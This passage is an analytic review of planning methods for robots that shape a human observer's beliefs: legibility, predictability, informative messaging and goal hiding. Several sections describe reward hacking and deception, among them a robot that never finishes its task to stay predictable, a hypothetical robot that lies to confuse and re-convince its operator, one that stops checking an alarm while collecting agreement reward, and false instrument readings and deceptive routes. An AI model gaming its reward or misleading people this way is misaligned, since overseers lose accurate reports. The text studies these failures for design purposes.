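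If the camera misses the robot half the time, a sighting on the left still raises the probability of goal A to 80 per cent. But an empty picture lowers it only to 40 per cent, because an empty picture has a probability of 0.6 if the goal is A and 0.9 if it is B. After an empty picture, she must also allow for a one-in-three chance that the robot is on the left and the camera missed it.

The observer's belief about the target follows from her belief about the state. If the target is a goal, she adds up the probabilities of all the states with that goal. If it is the robot's next action, she averages the probability of that action across the states, weighting each state by how likely she thinks it is.

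### Legibility and explicability

Both rewards carry over from the OAMDP, and explicability is unchanged. The legibility reward is again meant to be minus the Euclidean distance from the observer's belief to certainty in the true goal, but the formula Lepers and colleagues print is the square root of that distance. The French version has the same root next to the words "distance euclidienne". The published version, a short abstract at the AAMAS conference in 2025, leaves the formula out, so it doesn't settle which was intended.

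The difference could affect the robot's behaviour. Both formulas rank any two beliefs in the same order, but the robot maximizes a sum over many steps, so they can favour different paths. With two goals and a belief of 50 per cent in the true one, the distance is 0.71 and its square root is 0.84. At 99 per cent, the distance is 0.014, but the square root is still 0.12. A robot penalized by the square root at every step therefore has much more reason to remove the observer's last doubts.

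### Predictability one step at a time

In the OAMDP, predictability needed a separate type for every possible path. Lepers, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*, avoid this by having the observer make a fresh guess at each step. She guesses either the robot's next action or the next state. She picks whatever she considers most likely, and chooses at random if there is a tie. The reward is then

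R = pred − 1

where pred is the probability that her guess is right. If the robot's move is one of k options that tie for most likely, pred is 1/k. If the move isn't among them, pred is 0. Without discounting, the total reward is minus the number of wrong guesses she can expect to make.

When the observer sees everything, her guess depends only on the robot's current square. The problem is then an ordinary MDP, and value iteration solves it.

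The resulting robot avoids open rooms. A robot that crosses a room from corner to corner with four moves right and four moves up has 70 equally short paths. Until it reaches a wall next to the exit, two moves are equally good at each step, so the observer guesses the next move wrong half the time. Along that wall, only one move is efficient. The predictable robot therefore heads for the nearer of the two walls by the exit and follows it, or takes a longer route through a corridor. In another test, the robot carried water to fires, and it sometimes skipped the nearest fire or water source and chose a pair with a more predictable route between them. This reward has no term for the task, so extra distance does not reduce it.

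Predicting a robot's actions is usually equivalent to predicting its states, but not on slippery ground. One maze had two corridors with the same average travel time, but in one of them the robot could slide one or two squares. The observer could correctly guess "forward" in both corridors, so a robot rewarded for predictable actions had no preference. A robot rewarded for predictable states took the corridor without slippery squares.

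Lepers and colleagues also tested this on people. They recruited 20 participants and excluded one for slow responses. Each participant watched three robots in seven mazes and guessed each move in advance by pressing an arrow key. The first robot took a shortest path and chose at random between equally good moves. The second also took a shortest path but broke ties in a fixed order, such as always trying up before right. The third maximized the predictability reward.

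| Robot | Moves over all seven mazes | Errors expected by the model | Errors people made | Errors people made in the largest maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ties | 189 | 28.6 | 32.1 | 12.8 |
| Fixed order | 189 | 23.9 | 17.2 | 10.1 |
| Predictable | 192 | 13.9 | 10.3 | 2.3 |

The error totals here are sums over the seven mazes. The paper's totals for people's errors are about 5 per cent lower, as they would be if divided by 20 participants instead of 19.

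The predictable robot needed only three more moves and led to about a third as many errors as the robot with random ties. Its advantage over the fixed-order robot comes entirely from the largest maze, which Lepers and colleagues designed so that knowing the fixed order would help little. In the other six mazes together, people made 7.1 errors with the fixed-order robot and 8.0 with the predictable one. They had quickly learned the fixed order, and the observer model doesn't allow for such learning. They also tended to make mistakes when the predictable robot changed direction, even where its next move was unambiguous under the model. Even so, 11 of 19 participants ranked the predictable robot easiest to anticipate, while 7 chose the fixed-order robot and 1 chose the robot with random ties.

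### In and out of view

The PO-OAMDP experiments used simulated mazes and no human participants. The main maze for legibility is an open space with three possible goals on the far side and a single row across it where the observer can see the robot. She knows where the robot starts and always knows when it has reached its goal. She assumes it loses 0.01 in reward for each move and 1 for hitting a wall.

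The observer allows for a good deal of wandering by the robot, so one sighting is weak evidence. Lepers and colleagues say her softmax, with a β of 100, rarely picks poor actions, but β multiplies a step penalty of only 0.01. The effect is the same as in the earlier maze, where β and the step penalty were both 1.

If the goal is on the left, the robot stays out of sight until it reaches the leftmost visible square, because going straight up into the visible row would make it appear in the middle and slightly raise the observer's belief in the middle goal. It appears at the leftmost square, steps out of view, comes back and then leaves for the goal. Disappearing from that square also raises her belief in the left goal, since a robot heading for another goal might have moved along the row and stayed in view. If the goal is in the middle, the robot does the same at the middle square.

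Every move has the same penalty, so we can calculate path lengths from the task rewards in the results. With the left goal, the legible robot takes 16 moves and an efficient one takes 14. The two extra moves are enough for one return to the visible square. With the middle goal, the legible robot takes 20 moves and an efficient one takes 12, and the eight extra moves are enough for four returns.

Going back makes sense because the robot loses reward for the observer's doubt at every step, including later steps when it is hidden. Suppose her belief is 0.3 from certainty and one more appearance would reduce this distance to 0.1. Going back takes two moves and adds at most 0.62 to the robot's losses, from two more steps at 0.3 and two step penalties. It then saves 0.2 on every remaining step, so it is worthwhile if at least four steps remain.

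In a smaller maze, where the goal is close to the visible row, the robot doesn't go back, but it still informs the observer by its absence. On the second step it avoids a visible square where she would have expected to see a robot heading for the middle goal, and her belief in that goal falls because she sees nothing there. The robot then appears one square further left, moves left once more in full view and goes to its goal. The observer is left in some doubt for only one step.

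Another maze has two routes to the left goal, a short one up the left side and a longer one on the right with more visible squares. The robot takes the short route if the observer sees it every time it enters a visible square, and the long route if she sees it only half the time. At those odds, passing through one visible square gives the robot a 50 per cent chance of being seen, and passing through three gives it about 88 per cent. On the short route, it might have to wait in view until the camera detected it. The observer considers the long route less likely for a robot with this goal, so her belief in the true goal rises more gradually.

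In the main maze, the explicable robot goes straight to the middle square of the visible row, which the legible robot avoids when its goal is on the left. A robot heading for any of the three goals might plausibly appear there, but a robot moving at random probably wouldn't have got that far. In the smaller maze, disappearing on the next step is further evidence of purpose, because a robot moving at random would have had a 50 per cent chance of staying in the row. The observer learns that the robot has a goal, but remains unsure which one until the robot arrives.

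### What the robots gained and what it took

Lepers and colleagues compare each observer-aware robot with an efficient robot that ignores the observer and with one that follows the softmax policy the observer expects. In the table below, the first number is the total reward on the robot's own criterion, and the number in brackets is the task reward alone. The total includes the task reward for legibility and action predictability, but not for the other two criteria. Each figure is an average over 1,000 simulated runs.

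| Criterion | Observer-aware robot | Efficient robot | Softmax robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | −3.59 (−0.15) | −4.12 (−0.13) | −6.76 (−0.20) |
| Legibility, middle goal | −3.10 (−0.18) | −3.56 (−0.11) | −7.59 (−0.20) |
| Legibility, half of sightings fail | −3.02 (−0.10) | −3.26 (−0.08) | −4.32 (−0.10) |
| Explicability | −1.05 (−0.13) | −1.51 (−0.13) | −3.09 (−0.20) |
| Action predictability | −1.61 (−0.13) | −3.41 (−0.13) | −6.30 (−0.16) |
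| State predictability | −2.46 (−0.17) | −8.40 (−0.13) | −10.99 (−0.17) |

Lepers and colleagues report large gains over their baseline, the softmax robot. But this robot wanders, so it spends longer in the maze and loses reward throughout for the observer's doubt. Compared with the efficient robot, a more demanding baseline, planning for the observer reduces the loss by 13 per cent for legibility with either goal, and by only 7 per cent when half the sightings fail. The reduction is 30 per cent for explicability, 53 per cent for action predictability and 71 per cent for state predictability.

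Two of these gains required no extra moves. The explicable and action-predictable robots have the same task reward as the efficient one, to two decimal places, so they were choosing among routes of about the same length. The legible robot takes longer, by an amount that depends on the weight of the step penalty relative to the belief reward. Lepers and colleagues' French paper mentions that, instead of choosing a weight, one can maximize the belief reward while keeping the task reward above a fixed minimum. The best policy may then have to choose some actions at random.

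As with the OAMDP, all these scores were computed with the same observer model that the robots used for planning. The closest test with people is the experiment on predictability, but its participants could see the whole maze.

### The robot that never arrives

A belief-dependent reward can leave a robot with no reason to finish its task. Lepers and colleagues prove this for state predictability using an example with two states, "start" and "goal". One action always leaves the robot at the start. The other reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it at the start. The observer expects the robot to be efficient and keep trying the second action. But each attempt will probably fail, so she guesses at every step that the robot will still be at the start. If the robot never tries to leave, she is always right and its total reward is 0. If it keeps trying, she is wrong once, on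 the step when it succeeds, and its total reward is −1, so it is optimal for the robot never to reach the goal.

Action predictability doesn't have this problem if the observer sees everything. A robot that goes round in circles must at some point make a move that an efficient robot wouldn't make there. The observer guesses wrong each time this happens, so the losses grow without limit.

The argument fails once part of the maze is hidden, because the observer's guesses no longer follow the robot's real position. In Lepers and colleagues' predictability maze, only three squares are visible, including the goal. With the predictability reward alone, the robot goes to a hidden spot and chooses "down" forever. The observer thinks it is probably somewhere else, where "down" is the efficient move, so she correctly guesses "down" every time. The robot loses no more reward and avoids crossing an open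 room where its moves would be harder to guess.

Legibility can fail in a similar way. Once the observer is nearly certain of the goal, the penalty per step is tiny, and it can keep shrinking as the robot shows itself repeatedly. An endless series of penalties of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on adds up to only about 0.11. The robot might lose more than that by walking to its goal out of sight.

Adding a small penalty for every step fixes this. Without discounting, a robot that never arrives then accumulates an infinite total penalty, however small the penalty per step, so any policy that is sure to arrive does better. In the predictability maze, the robot with this penalty first passes through a visible square, so the observer sees early which way it has gone. It then crosses the open room to the goal.

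With discounting, the penalty also has to be large enough. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 0.01 per step, so an endless run of step penalties adds up to only 1. If the two-state example had these settings, staying at the start would be worth −1.00 and trying to leave about −1.01, so the robot would still stay. The repair worked in the maze partly because the robot can stay in place there only by pushing against a wall, which carries a penalty of 1 each time.

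The robot rewarded for state predictability reached the goal in this maze even without a step penalty. It sometimes went back a square, because the observer allows for random backward steps and her best guess of its position can fall behind its actual position. Judging by its task reward, it took about four more moves than the efficient robot.

### Solving the planning problem

Because the observer is Bayesian, the robot can plan over state-belief pairs, as in an OAMDP. The belief now covers everything she can't see, including the robot's position. Lepers and colleagues solve the problem with a version of *heuristic search value iteration* (HSVI), an algorithm that Smith and Simmons introduced for POMDPs in 2004.

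HSVI stores two estimates of the best total reward obtainable from each situation, one too high and one too low. It simulates a run in which the robot always takes the action that looks best under the high estimate. At each step it follows the outcome that contributes most to the gap between the estimates, and it then goes back through the steps in reverse order, updating both estimates. It stops when the gap at the starting point is within a threshold, which Lepers and colleagues set at 0.001. They allowed each problem up to an hour.

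In a POMDP, one update improves the value estimates for many beliefs at once. Fehr, Buffet and colleagues (2018) explain in *rho-POMDPs have Lipschitz-Continuous epsilon-Optimal Value Functions* that many of the best POMDP solvers rely on the value function being convex to do this. Here the value function need not be convex, and it can jump where the probability she gives to something reaches zero. Suppose only a robot heading for A would make a certain move. If she gives A one chance in a million, seeing this move makes her certain of A. If she gives A no chance, Bayes' rule would have to divide by zero. Knowing the value of the first belief therefore doesn't help estimate the value of the second, although the two beliefs are almost identical.

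For this reason, the algorithm stores a separate value for each pair of state and belief that it visits. It also needs new starting estimates. Lepers and colleagues base their low estimate on the robot's ability to go straight to its goal. If the worst penalty is 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, a robot that can reach its goal in 14 moves can't be forced to lose more than about 13 in belief penalties. Assuming the worst possible reward at every step forever would instead give a low estimate of −100 everywhere. Their high estimate is the task reward that an efficient robot would get if the observer's belief were always perfect.

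These estimates generally gave better results in the same computing time, especially for legibility and explicability, which were the slowest to solve. The predictability problems were much faster to solve, probably because their maze was mostly corridors, which left fewer paths to consider.

A later version of the algorithm does generalize between beliefs. It uses *Lipschitz continuity*, which means the value can't change faster than some fixed rate as the belief changes. A value calculated for one belief therefore limits the possible values for nearby beliefs, and these limits form a cone around it. LORIA, the computer science laboratory where Lepers and colleagues work, describes this version in its *Rapport d’activité 2025* (2025). Fehr and colleagues had earlier used the same property for robots rewarded for their own beliefs.

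### Doors and intruders

In these experiments, the observer is uncertain about the robot. Lepers and colleagues also sketch three scenarios in which the observer would learn about the world or the progress of a task from the robot's movements. They did not implement or test any of them.

The first is set in an office with two doors that may be locked, in an area the observer can't see. The robot has to cross the office. It can go through the first door and reappear at a near exit, or take a longer route through both doors and reappear at a far exit. If the observer sees it at the far exit, she knows that both doors are unlocked, even though she has never seen them. A reward that depends on her belief about the doors could therefore make the longer route worthwhile.

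Lepers and colleagues write that the robot's reappearing at the near exit would give her no information about the second door. But in their French paper, they write that it would slightly raise the probability that this door is locked, which follows from Bayes' rule if she thinks the robot might have used the door. Suppose she starts with a 50 per cent belief that the door is locked, and expects a robot to choose the far exit one time in five when it is unlocked. Seeing the robot at the near exit then raises her belief that the door is locked to about 56 per cent. If the door is unlocked, a robot that takes the efficient route leaves her slightly worse informed.

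In the second scenario, a robot tracks intruders in an area the observer can't see. She expects it to get as close to an intruder as it can. When several paths would bring it equally close, the robot can use this expectation by choosing one where she can often see it. She then estimates the intruder's position from where the robot goes. The method would fail if she didn't know the robot's goal, because she couldn't infer anything about the intruder from the robot's position.

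In the third scenario, the job has several stages. The robot takes a longer, partly visible path that is consistent with only one stage, so that a human colleague can tell how far the job has got and when to do her part.

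## Robots that inform a remote human

A robot that is mostly out of sight can tell a human about a hidden door by where it reappears. With a radio link, it can send her a message instead, and the designer has to decide which messages are worth sending. One group of researchers scores a message by how much it reduces the human's uncertainty, another by how much of her map she changes, and a third by whether she ends up agreeing with the robot.

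### A search robot and its reports

Chitnis and colleagues imagine an operator in charge of several rescue robots at different disaster sites. She doesn't have time to watch every robot's video feed, and she wants to hear about victims but not every pile of rubble. At each step, a robot takes one action and can also send one message.

In their main test, M objects are scattered over an N × N grid, and the robot has to find and recover them all. Each object has a type, and the robot can check a square for only one type at a time, so a failed check rules out only that type. The penalty is 1 for a move, 5 for a check, 20 for a recovery and 100 for a failed recovery. A message states whether a particular type of object is at a particular square.

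Each message also includes the probability that the robot gives to the statement. The human updates by *Jeffrey's rule*, adopting the robot's probability for the statement and keeping the relative odds of everything else. Suppose she gives each of four types a probability of 25 per cent, and the robot reports type 2 with a probability of 80 per cent. She then raises type 2 to 80 per cent and lowers each of the others to about 7 per cent.

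The robot knows the human's initial belief and is her only source of information, so it can calculate her belief at every step, as in an observer-aware MDP. In the model, her knowledge also goes slowly out of date, so she never rules anything out completely.

### Weighted entropy

Ordinary entropy treats all uncertainty alike. *Weighted entropy* gives each possibility i a weight wᵢ, which stands for how much the human cares about it:

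S_w(b) = −Σᵢ wᵢ × bᵢ × ln bᵢ

Suppose only type 1 has any weight. Once the human has ruled out type 1, her weighted entropy is 0, even if she has no idea which of the other types is there.

The *gain* of a message is the human's weighted entropy before the message minus her weighted entropy after it. The robot's score is f(gain), where the human chooses the function f to suit her preferences.

Chitnis and colleagues illustrate this with a single square holding one of four types of object, with weights of 10, 5, 1 and 1. The human initially assigns each type a probability of 25 per cent, which gives a weighted entropy of 17 × 0.25 × ln 4, or 5.89. The robot checks for type 3, then type 1, then type 2, and finds that the object is type 2.

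| Message | Her belief before | Her belief after | Weighted entropy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not type 3" | A quarter on each type | A third each on types 1, 2 and 4 | 5.86 | 0.03 |
| "Not type 1" | A quarter on each type | A third each on types 2, 3 and 4 | 2.56 | 3.33 |
| "Type 2" | A third each on types 2, 3 and 4 | Certain of type 2 | 0 | 2.56 |

The second row starts from even odds because the robot never sends the first message. In all their experiments, any message with a gain below 1 scores −10, while silence scores 0.001.

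Whether the robot sends the second message depends on f. If f is the natural logarithm, reporting in two parts scores ln 3.33 + ln 2.56, or about 2.14, while waiting for the full answer scores ln 5.89, or about 1.77, so the robot reports in two parts. If f is the square, reporting in two parts scores about 17.7 and waiting scores 34.7, so the robot waits until it has found the object.

Chitnis and colleagues describe a third option, f(gain) = gain, as suiting a human who wants the robot to be greedy and send the highest-scoring message at each step. But gains add up, so two reports here, scoring 3.33 and 2.56, earn the same total as one full report, 5.89. Apart from the threshold and the tiny reward for silence, this total depends only on the human's initial and final beliefs. A rescue operator who wants news early would have to choose the logarithm or add a penalty for delay.

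The weights also have less effect than the rescue example suggests. Any belief held with certainty has a weighted entropy of 0. Starting from even odds, the message "type 3 is here" therefore gains 5.89, the same as "type 1 is here", although the human cares ten times as much about type 1. If type 1 is a victim and type 3 is rubble, the robot gets the same reward for reporting either one. The weights do affect the gain from messages that leave some uncertainty. Ruling out type 1 gains 3.33, while ruling out type 3 gains 0.03. This may be why Chitnis and colleagues found that messages about higher-weighted types scored more in their gridworld.

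Reporting relevant news can lower the robot's score. After the first check, the robot's probability for type 1 rises from 25 to 33 per cent. Reporting this would raise the human's weighted entropy from 5.89 to 6.00, because she would be less sure about the type she cares about most. The robot would score −10 for telling her that a victim is now more likely, so it does not send the report.

### How often the robot speaks

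The table below gives the average number of messages per step over 100 simulated runs, with the total score in brackets. In these runs the robot knows the weights and f. Total scores in different rows are in different units, so only the message rates can be compared between rows.

| Score f | 4 × 4 grid, 1 object | 4 × 4 grid, 5 objects | 6 × 6 grid, 5 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0.39 (68) | 0.32 (91) | 0.30 (142) |
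| Identity | 0.34 (375) | 0.25 (715) | 0.24 (919) |
| Square | 0.25 (13,274) | 0.20 (33,222) | 0.19 (41,575) |

As expected from the four-type example, the logarithm produces the most messages and the square the fewest. With one object, the robot sends a message on about two steps in five under the logarithm and on one step in four under the square.

The same order appears in a second test, where a simulated robot arm looks for objects on several tables and the human wants to know which table each object is on. The rates run from 0.52 to 0.71 under the square, from 0.89 to 1.56 under the identity, and from 1.05 to 1.70 under the logarithm. Rates above 1 don't fit the formal model, which allows one message per step, so the robot in this test must have been able to send more than one.

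A real operator would probably find it hard to write down her weights, so Chitnis and colleagues also let the robot learn them, along with f, from noisy scores that the human gives after each message. The robot sends messages at random at first, then shifts over the first 20 episodes to those it currently estimates will score highly. A small neural network predicts the score from the change in each term of the entropy formula. When the researchers changed the weights partway through, the robot's scores recovered after another period of exploration. The robot also learned to cope with a human who disliked getting messages on two steps in a row. The human was simulated in all these tests, and her scores followed the weighted-entropy formula, so the tests don't show whether real people's preferences have this form.

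### The task comes first

Miura and Zilberstein's robots trade the task against the belief reward at a rate set by the weight λ. The search robot's reward is instead a *lexicographically* ordered pair, with the task reward first and the human's score second. The robot uses the score only to choose between plans that are equally good for the task. A plan that finishes the search one step sooner beats any slower plan, however much more the human would learn from the slower one.

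For a rescue robot this is a sensible default, since few operators would want it to delay reaching a victim to improve its reports. It also makes planning easier. Messages take no time and the human can't affect the site, so the robot can solve the search as an ordinary POMDP and then plan the messages. To keep message planning manageable, the planner assumes that the most likely observation will always occur, finds the sequence of messages with the highest total score, and replans whenever an observation turns out differently. Planning took 5 to 7 seconds on the 4 × 4 grid and about 24 seconds on the 6 × 6 grid.

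Chitnis and colleagues prove that planning in these two stages is optimal, at least before the approximation, but their proof does not account for ties. If two search routes are equally good for the task, the robot should take the one that allows better reports. The published algorithm chooses a route before evaluating any messages. Ties are likely in a grid where every square starts out equally promising.

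In a small problem with a finite number of plans, a designer can get the same behaviour from a single reward with a very large weight on the task, provided that she knows how large the weight has to be. In general, no weight is large enough. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces this to the *continuity* axiom of expected utility theory. According to this axiom, if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q.

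The search robot's preferences violate the continuity axiom. Let p be a ten-step search with full reports, q a ten-step search with no reports, and r an eleven-step search with full reports. Any gamble between p and r with some chance of r takes more than ten steps on average, so the robot prefers q. With no chance of r, the gamble is just p, which the robot prefers to q. So no gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences that satisfy the other axioms but not continuity correspond to a list of utilities compared in order.

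Shakerinava and colleagues are concerned with safety, where a designer might accept that no gain in performance makes up for a slightly higher risk. Such a strict priority is harder to defend when a robot saves one step but leaves its operator ignorant of something she badly wants to know. *Lexicographic value iteration* can relax this priority. In the version in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), the planner keeps every action that comes within a small tolerance of the best for the first objective, then chooses among these by the second. A search robot planned this way could take short detours to make a report, and it would no longer have to break ties arbitrarily.

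The order of objectives can also vary from place to place. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) assigns each state to a context and gives each context its own order of objectives. A designer could then rank reporting first, for example, in a part of the site that rescuers are about to enter.

### Honest by construction

The search robot's score compares the human's beliefs before and after a message, but compares neither with what is actually in the square. The robot is honest only because the model attaches the robot's own probability to every message, so the robot can choose which statement to send but can't change the probability sent with it.

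If the robot could choose the number it reports, it could raise its score by lying. Before its first check, it could tell the human that type 2 is certainly there and score 34.7 under the square score. It could then tell her that type 2 has a probability of only 25 per cent, which would return her to about even odds and score −10. Announcing type 2 again would score roughly another 34.7, so the robot would gain about 25 each time it confused her and convinced her again.

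Attaching the robot's own probability to each message prevents all of this, including while the robot is learning the human's preferences, because even a random message includes the robot's actual probability. The robot can still be selective about what it reports, as its silence about the likelier victim shows. The method also assumes that the robot's own belief is sound. If the robot overestimates its sensor's accuracy, the probability it reports will be overconfident, and the human will adopt that overconfidence.

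### An operator with a wrong map

Jeffrey's rule is a plausible guess at how someone would use a statement with a probability attached. Responses to photographs are harder to model, because people misjudge distances and overlook walls, so *IG-MCTS* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) learns the observer model from data. In a simulated maze called CoNav-Maze, a human operator has a map of the whole maze, but some of its walls are wrong. The robot sees its surroundings accurately, but only up to a short distance. The operator draws a route on her map, and the robot can follow it, leave it, or send her a camera image. She uses the image to correct her map and can then draw a better route.

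The robot's reward at each step is

R = R_task + ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖

where xₜ is the operator's map at time t. Each cell of the map either has a wall or doesn't, so the second term is the number of cells she changes. The task reward includes a bonus for reaching each goal and penalties for wasted steps and for straying from her route. Here, information is worth a fixed amount relative to the task, in contrast to the search robot's strict order. If a picture leads to enough edits, a detour to take it is worthwhile.

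The robot can't observe xₜ directly, so it has to predict what she will change. Chen and colleagues trained a convolutional neural network on 113 episodes in which people edited a map after seeing a robot's path and the pictures it had taken. The network's inputs are the current map, the robot's recent path and what the picture covers. For each cell, it outputs the probability that the person will add a wall and the probability that she will remove one. The expected information reward is the sum of these probabilities. For example, if a picture gives a 0.7 probability that she will add one wall, 0.2 that she will add another and 0.6 that she will remove a third, its expected information reward is 1.5.

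As a baseline, the researchers adapted a curve from perception research, in which a person's chance of noticing something depends on how far away it is. This baseline treats each cell separately. The network predicted people's edits to unfamiliar mazes substantially better than the baseline did, even when the researchers fitted the baseline to the test data.

Two of the test cases show why. In one, the robot photographed a long hallway, and the person added the wall at the far end to the map but not a nearer one. The far wall was in the centre of the picture and lined up with a wall already on the map. A rule based on distance gives this a low probability, but the network predicted it. In the other case, the person saw a nearby wall and marked it in the wrong place, and the network predicted that too.

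The second case is good for the network but is a problem for the reward, which counts wrong and right edits equally. If the robot expects a picture to make the operator add a wall where there isn't one, it gets the same reward as for a correction, and it can get that reward again when she removes the wall. As with the search robot, the safeguard restricts the messages, not the reward, since the robot can send only genuine photographs. But a genuine photograph can still mislead the operator, and this robot has a model of how that happens.

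### Planning with the learned model

The planner, IG-MCTS (information gain Monte Carlo tree search), belongs to the same family of methods as UCT. Each node in its tree combines a possible path for the robot with a possible state of the operator's map. When the search tests a picture, the network supplies a likely new map.

The robot also doesn't know what lies beyond the cells it has explored, so the planner assigns each unexplored cell a 50 per cent chance of containing a wall. If moving into an unexplored cell would lead to a return of 10, and the average return from the robot's present position is 4, the planner values the move at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, before applying the discount and adding the reward for the move itself.

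Robots with this planner behaved in ways that nobody had explicitly programmed. When an operator drew a route past the entrance to an alley that her map showed as closed, the robot stopped and turned to photograph the opening before going on. The robots also often stood at 45 degrees to a corner, so that one picture showed both walls.

### The eye-tracking study

Chen and colleagues tested their planner with people, which is unusual among the planners discussed so far. Participants worked with the robot in three ways. In teleoperation, they drove it with the arrow keys. In instruction-following, they drew a route, and the robot followed it until it finished or hit an obstacle. In both, the robot sent a picture at every step. In the third condition, the robot used IG-MCTS to choose its own moves and the pictures it sent. An eye tracker recorded pupil size, blinking, and how often participants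 looked back and forth between the camera view and the map.

An earlier version of the study, with ten graduate students, has the more detailed figures:

| Average per participant | Teleoperation | Instruction-following | IG-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures sent, in megabytes | 86.7 | 75.9 | 2.3 |
| Robot steps | 482 | 422 | 407 |
| Times the operator gave a route | – | 13.4 | 11.5 |
| Accuracy of the operator's map | 19% | 43% | 49% |
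| Gaze shifts per minute | 45.7 | 35.2 | 33.3 |

Pupils were smallest with IG-MCTS and largest with teleoperation, and people blinked most with IG-MCTS. Smaller pupils and more blinking are signs of lower mental effort. With ten people, none of the differences in task performance was statistically significant. The number of steps, for instance, had a standard deviation of 108 with IG-MCTS and 178 with teleoperation.

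The 2026 version had 14 participants. Chen and colleagues report that IG-MCTS reduced communication by over 97 per cent while the robot navigated about as well, and that eye-tracking measures again indicated less effort than with teleoperation.

The 97 per cent saving is limited evidence that the robot chooses its pictures well. The other two robots sent a picture at every step by design, so any robot that sent pictures only occasionally would have made a similar saving. In the ten-person version, each picture counted as 180 kilobytes, so 2.25 megabytes is between 12 and 13 pictures, or about one for each route the operator drew. A stricter test would compare IG-MCTS with a robot that sends the same number of pictures at fixed intervals, or whenever it gets stuck.

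Much of the drop in mental effort may also have come from not having to steer. Instruction-following also frees operators from steering, and it reduced gaze shifts from 45.7 to 35.2 per minute. IG-MCTS reduced them by only about two more. The map results are more encouraging for the reward, because operators' maps were at least as accurate after a dozen well-chosen pictures as after more than 400. Although the reward would also give credit for wrong edits, these averages show no sign that the robot made people's maps worse.

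### Paying for agreement

A designer who wants the human to hold true beliefs can make the reward depend on what is true. *A Unified Decision-Theoretic Model for Information Gathering and Communication Planning* (Renoux, Veiga and colleagues, 2020) presents a model of this kind, called com-POMDP-IR. A robot patrols a corridor with an alarm in the middle that can be green or red, and it has to keep a remote operator informed of the colour. The robot's state includes the alarm's actual colour and the colour the operator believes it to be. The robot is uncertain about both.

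At each step, the robot moves or looks, may send a message, and may also make a declaration, such as "we agree on red". The robot earns r_sync for that declaration if the alarm is red and the operator believes that it is red, and otherwise loses r_notSync. Declarations are used only for scoring and do not affect the alarm or the operator. They let the designer avoid a reward on beliefs. The reward depends only on the state and the action, so existing POMDP software can solve the problem with small changes.

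Let p be the robot's probability that the alarm is red, and q its probability that the operator believes so. Treating the two as independent, declaring agreement on red has an expected reward of

p × q × r_sync − (1 − p × q) × r_notSync

The designer chooses a threshold β and sets r_sync = r_notSync × (1 − β²) / β². The declaration then has a positive expected reward only if p × q is greater than β². If r_sync is 10, the penalty for a wrong declaration is about 5.6 when β is 0.6 and about 43 when β is 0.9.

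Renoux and colleagues intend β as a minimum for p and q separately, but the formula can let p fall below β. If messages always arrive, q is 1 as soon as the robot has reported "red", so p only has to exceed β², which is 0.36 when β is 0.6.

In their first experiment, the alarm starts green, turns red with probability 0.8, and turns back with probability 0.1. If these are probabilities per step, it is red about 89 per cent of the time in the long run. With β at 0.6, the robot reports "red" once, never looks at the alarm, and goes on collecting the reward for agreement. The operator's belief is then usually true, but the operator wouldn't find out if the alarm changed. With β at 0.9, the robot can't become sure enough about one of the colours to declare agreement on it. The robot looks at the alarm and then reports what it has seen, as the researchers wanted, when the thresholds are 0.8 for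 red and 0.7 for green.

Lost messages make agreement harder to reach, because the robot cannot be sure the operator has heard it. With 10 per cent of messages lost, it still reported both colours. With 30 per cent lost, it reported only red, the more likely colour. If the operator may change her mind between messages, the robot repeats itself to keep her belief up to date, and a higher penalty per message reduces the repetition. In another test, a simulated operator raised an alert whenever she received the message "red". With reliable messages, the pair did as well as a single planner controlling both the patrol and the alert. Losing 1 per cent of messages made no significant difference, and losing 10 per cent made the results more variable but still good on average.

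A robot with this reward has little to gain by lying. If it is sure that the alarm is green but tells the operator it is red, they agree on neither colour, and no declaration earns a reward. But its messages don't include probabilities, so it would report "red" where the search robot would have to report "red, 89 per cent".

### When a false reading helps

When the goal is for the human's belief to match the robot's, the most effective message is sometimes false. *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) considers users who misread their instruments in some consistent way. A software assistant forms a belief about the state of the world, then shows the user whatever will bring her belief closest to its own, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The assistant can replace the true reading with a different one if that would make her belief more accurate.

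To inform a remote user well, a robot has to know how she misreads things. Reddy and colleagues ask each user after a task what she was trying to do, work out which actions would have been close to optimal, and look for the way of forming beliefs that best explains what she did. Someone who keeps correcting a tilt too late, for instance, may be underestimating it.

The assistant was tested with 12 people on four tasks. In a video game about landing a spacecraft, it learned to exaggerate the tilt indicator, and people flew better, possibly because they tend to underestimate tilt. In a driving game with a delayed picture, it showed users a prediction of the car's current position. Users also did better at the other two tasks, recognizing images from a few pixels and navigating by landmarks.

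The search robot sends only honest messages, and its score doesn't depend on the truth. The tilt indicator is false, but the assistant's reward does check the belief it produces, though only against the assistant's own belief. The false reading helps only as long as the assistant's model of the user is right. It would make a pilot who reads the indicator correctly overestimate the tilt. The assistant updates its model after every task, which gives it a chance to detect such an error. Reddy and colleagues also assume that users don't change how they interpret the display once the assistant starts altering it, although they found that when people did adapt, their performance tended to improve.

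Under all these rewards, a change in the human's belief counts even if it doesn't affect what she does. In *MindHelper* (2026), by contrast, a household robot works out what a person wrongly believes and stays silent unless the mistake gets in the way of what he is doing. In one example, David is wrong about where the apple is. The robot leaves him with his false belief until he looks for the apple and can't find it, then takes it out of the refrigerator and hands it to him.

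## Robots that hide their goal

Sometimes the designer wants to hide the robot's goal from an observer, such as a thief following a cash truck. The planning methods that the last section used to inform a human also work for this if the robot is rewarded for the entropy of the observer's beliefs or for the observer's belief in a false goal, as described earlier.

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) starts with the example of an escort driver in Paris who has three possible destinations and doesn't want an observer to know which is real. The driver takes a route that makes slow progress towards all three. A later turn rules out one destination but leaves the other two plausible. This is dissimulation, because the driver keeps the observer uncertain without leading her to believe in a particular false destination.

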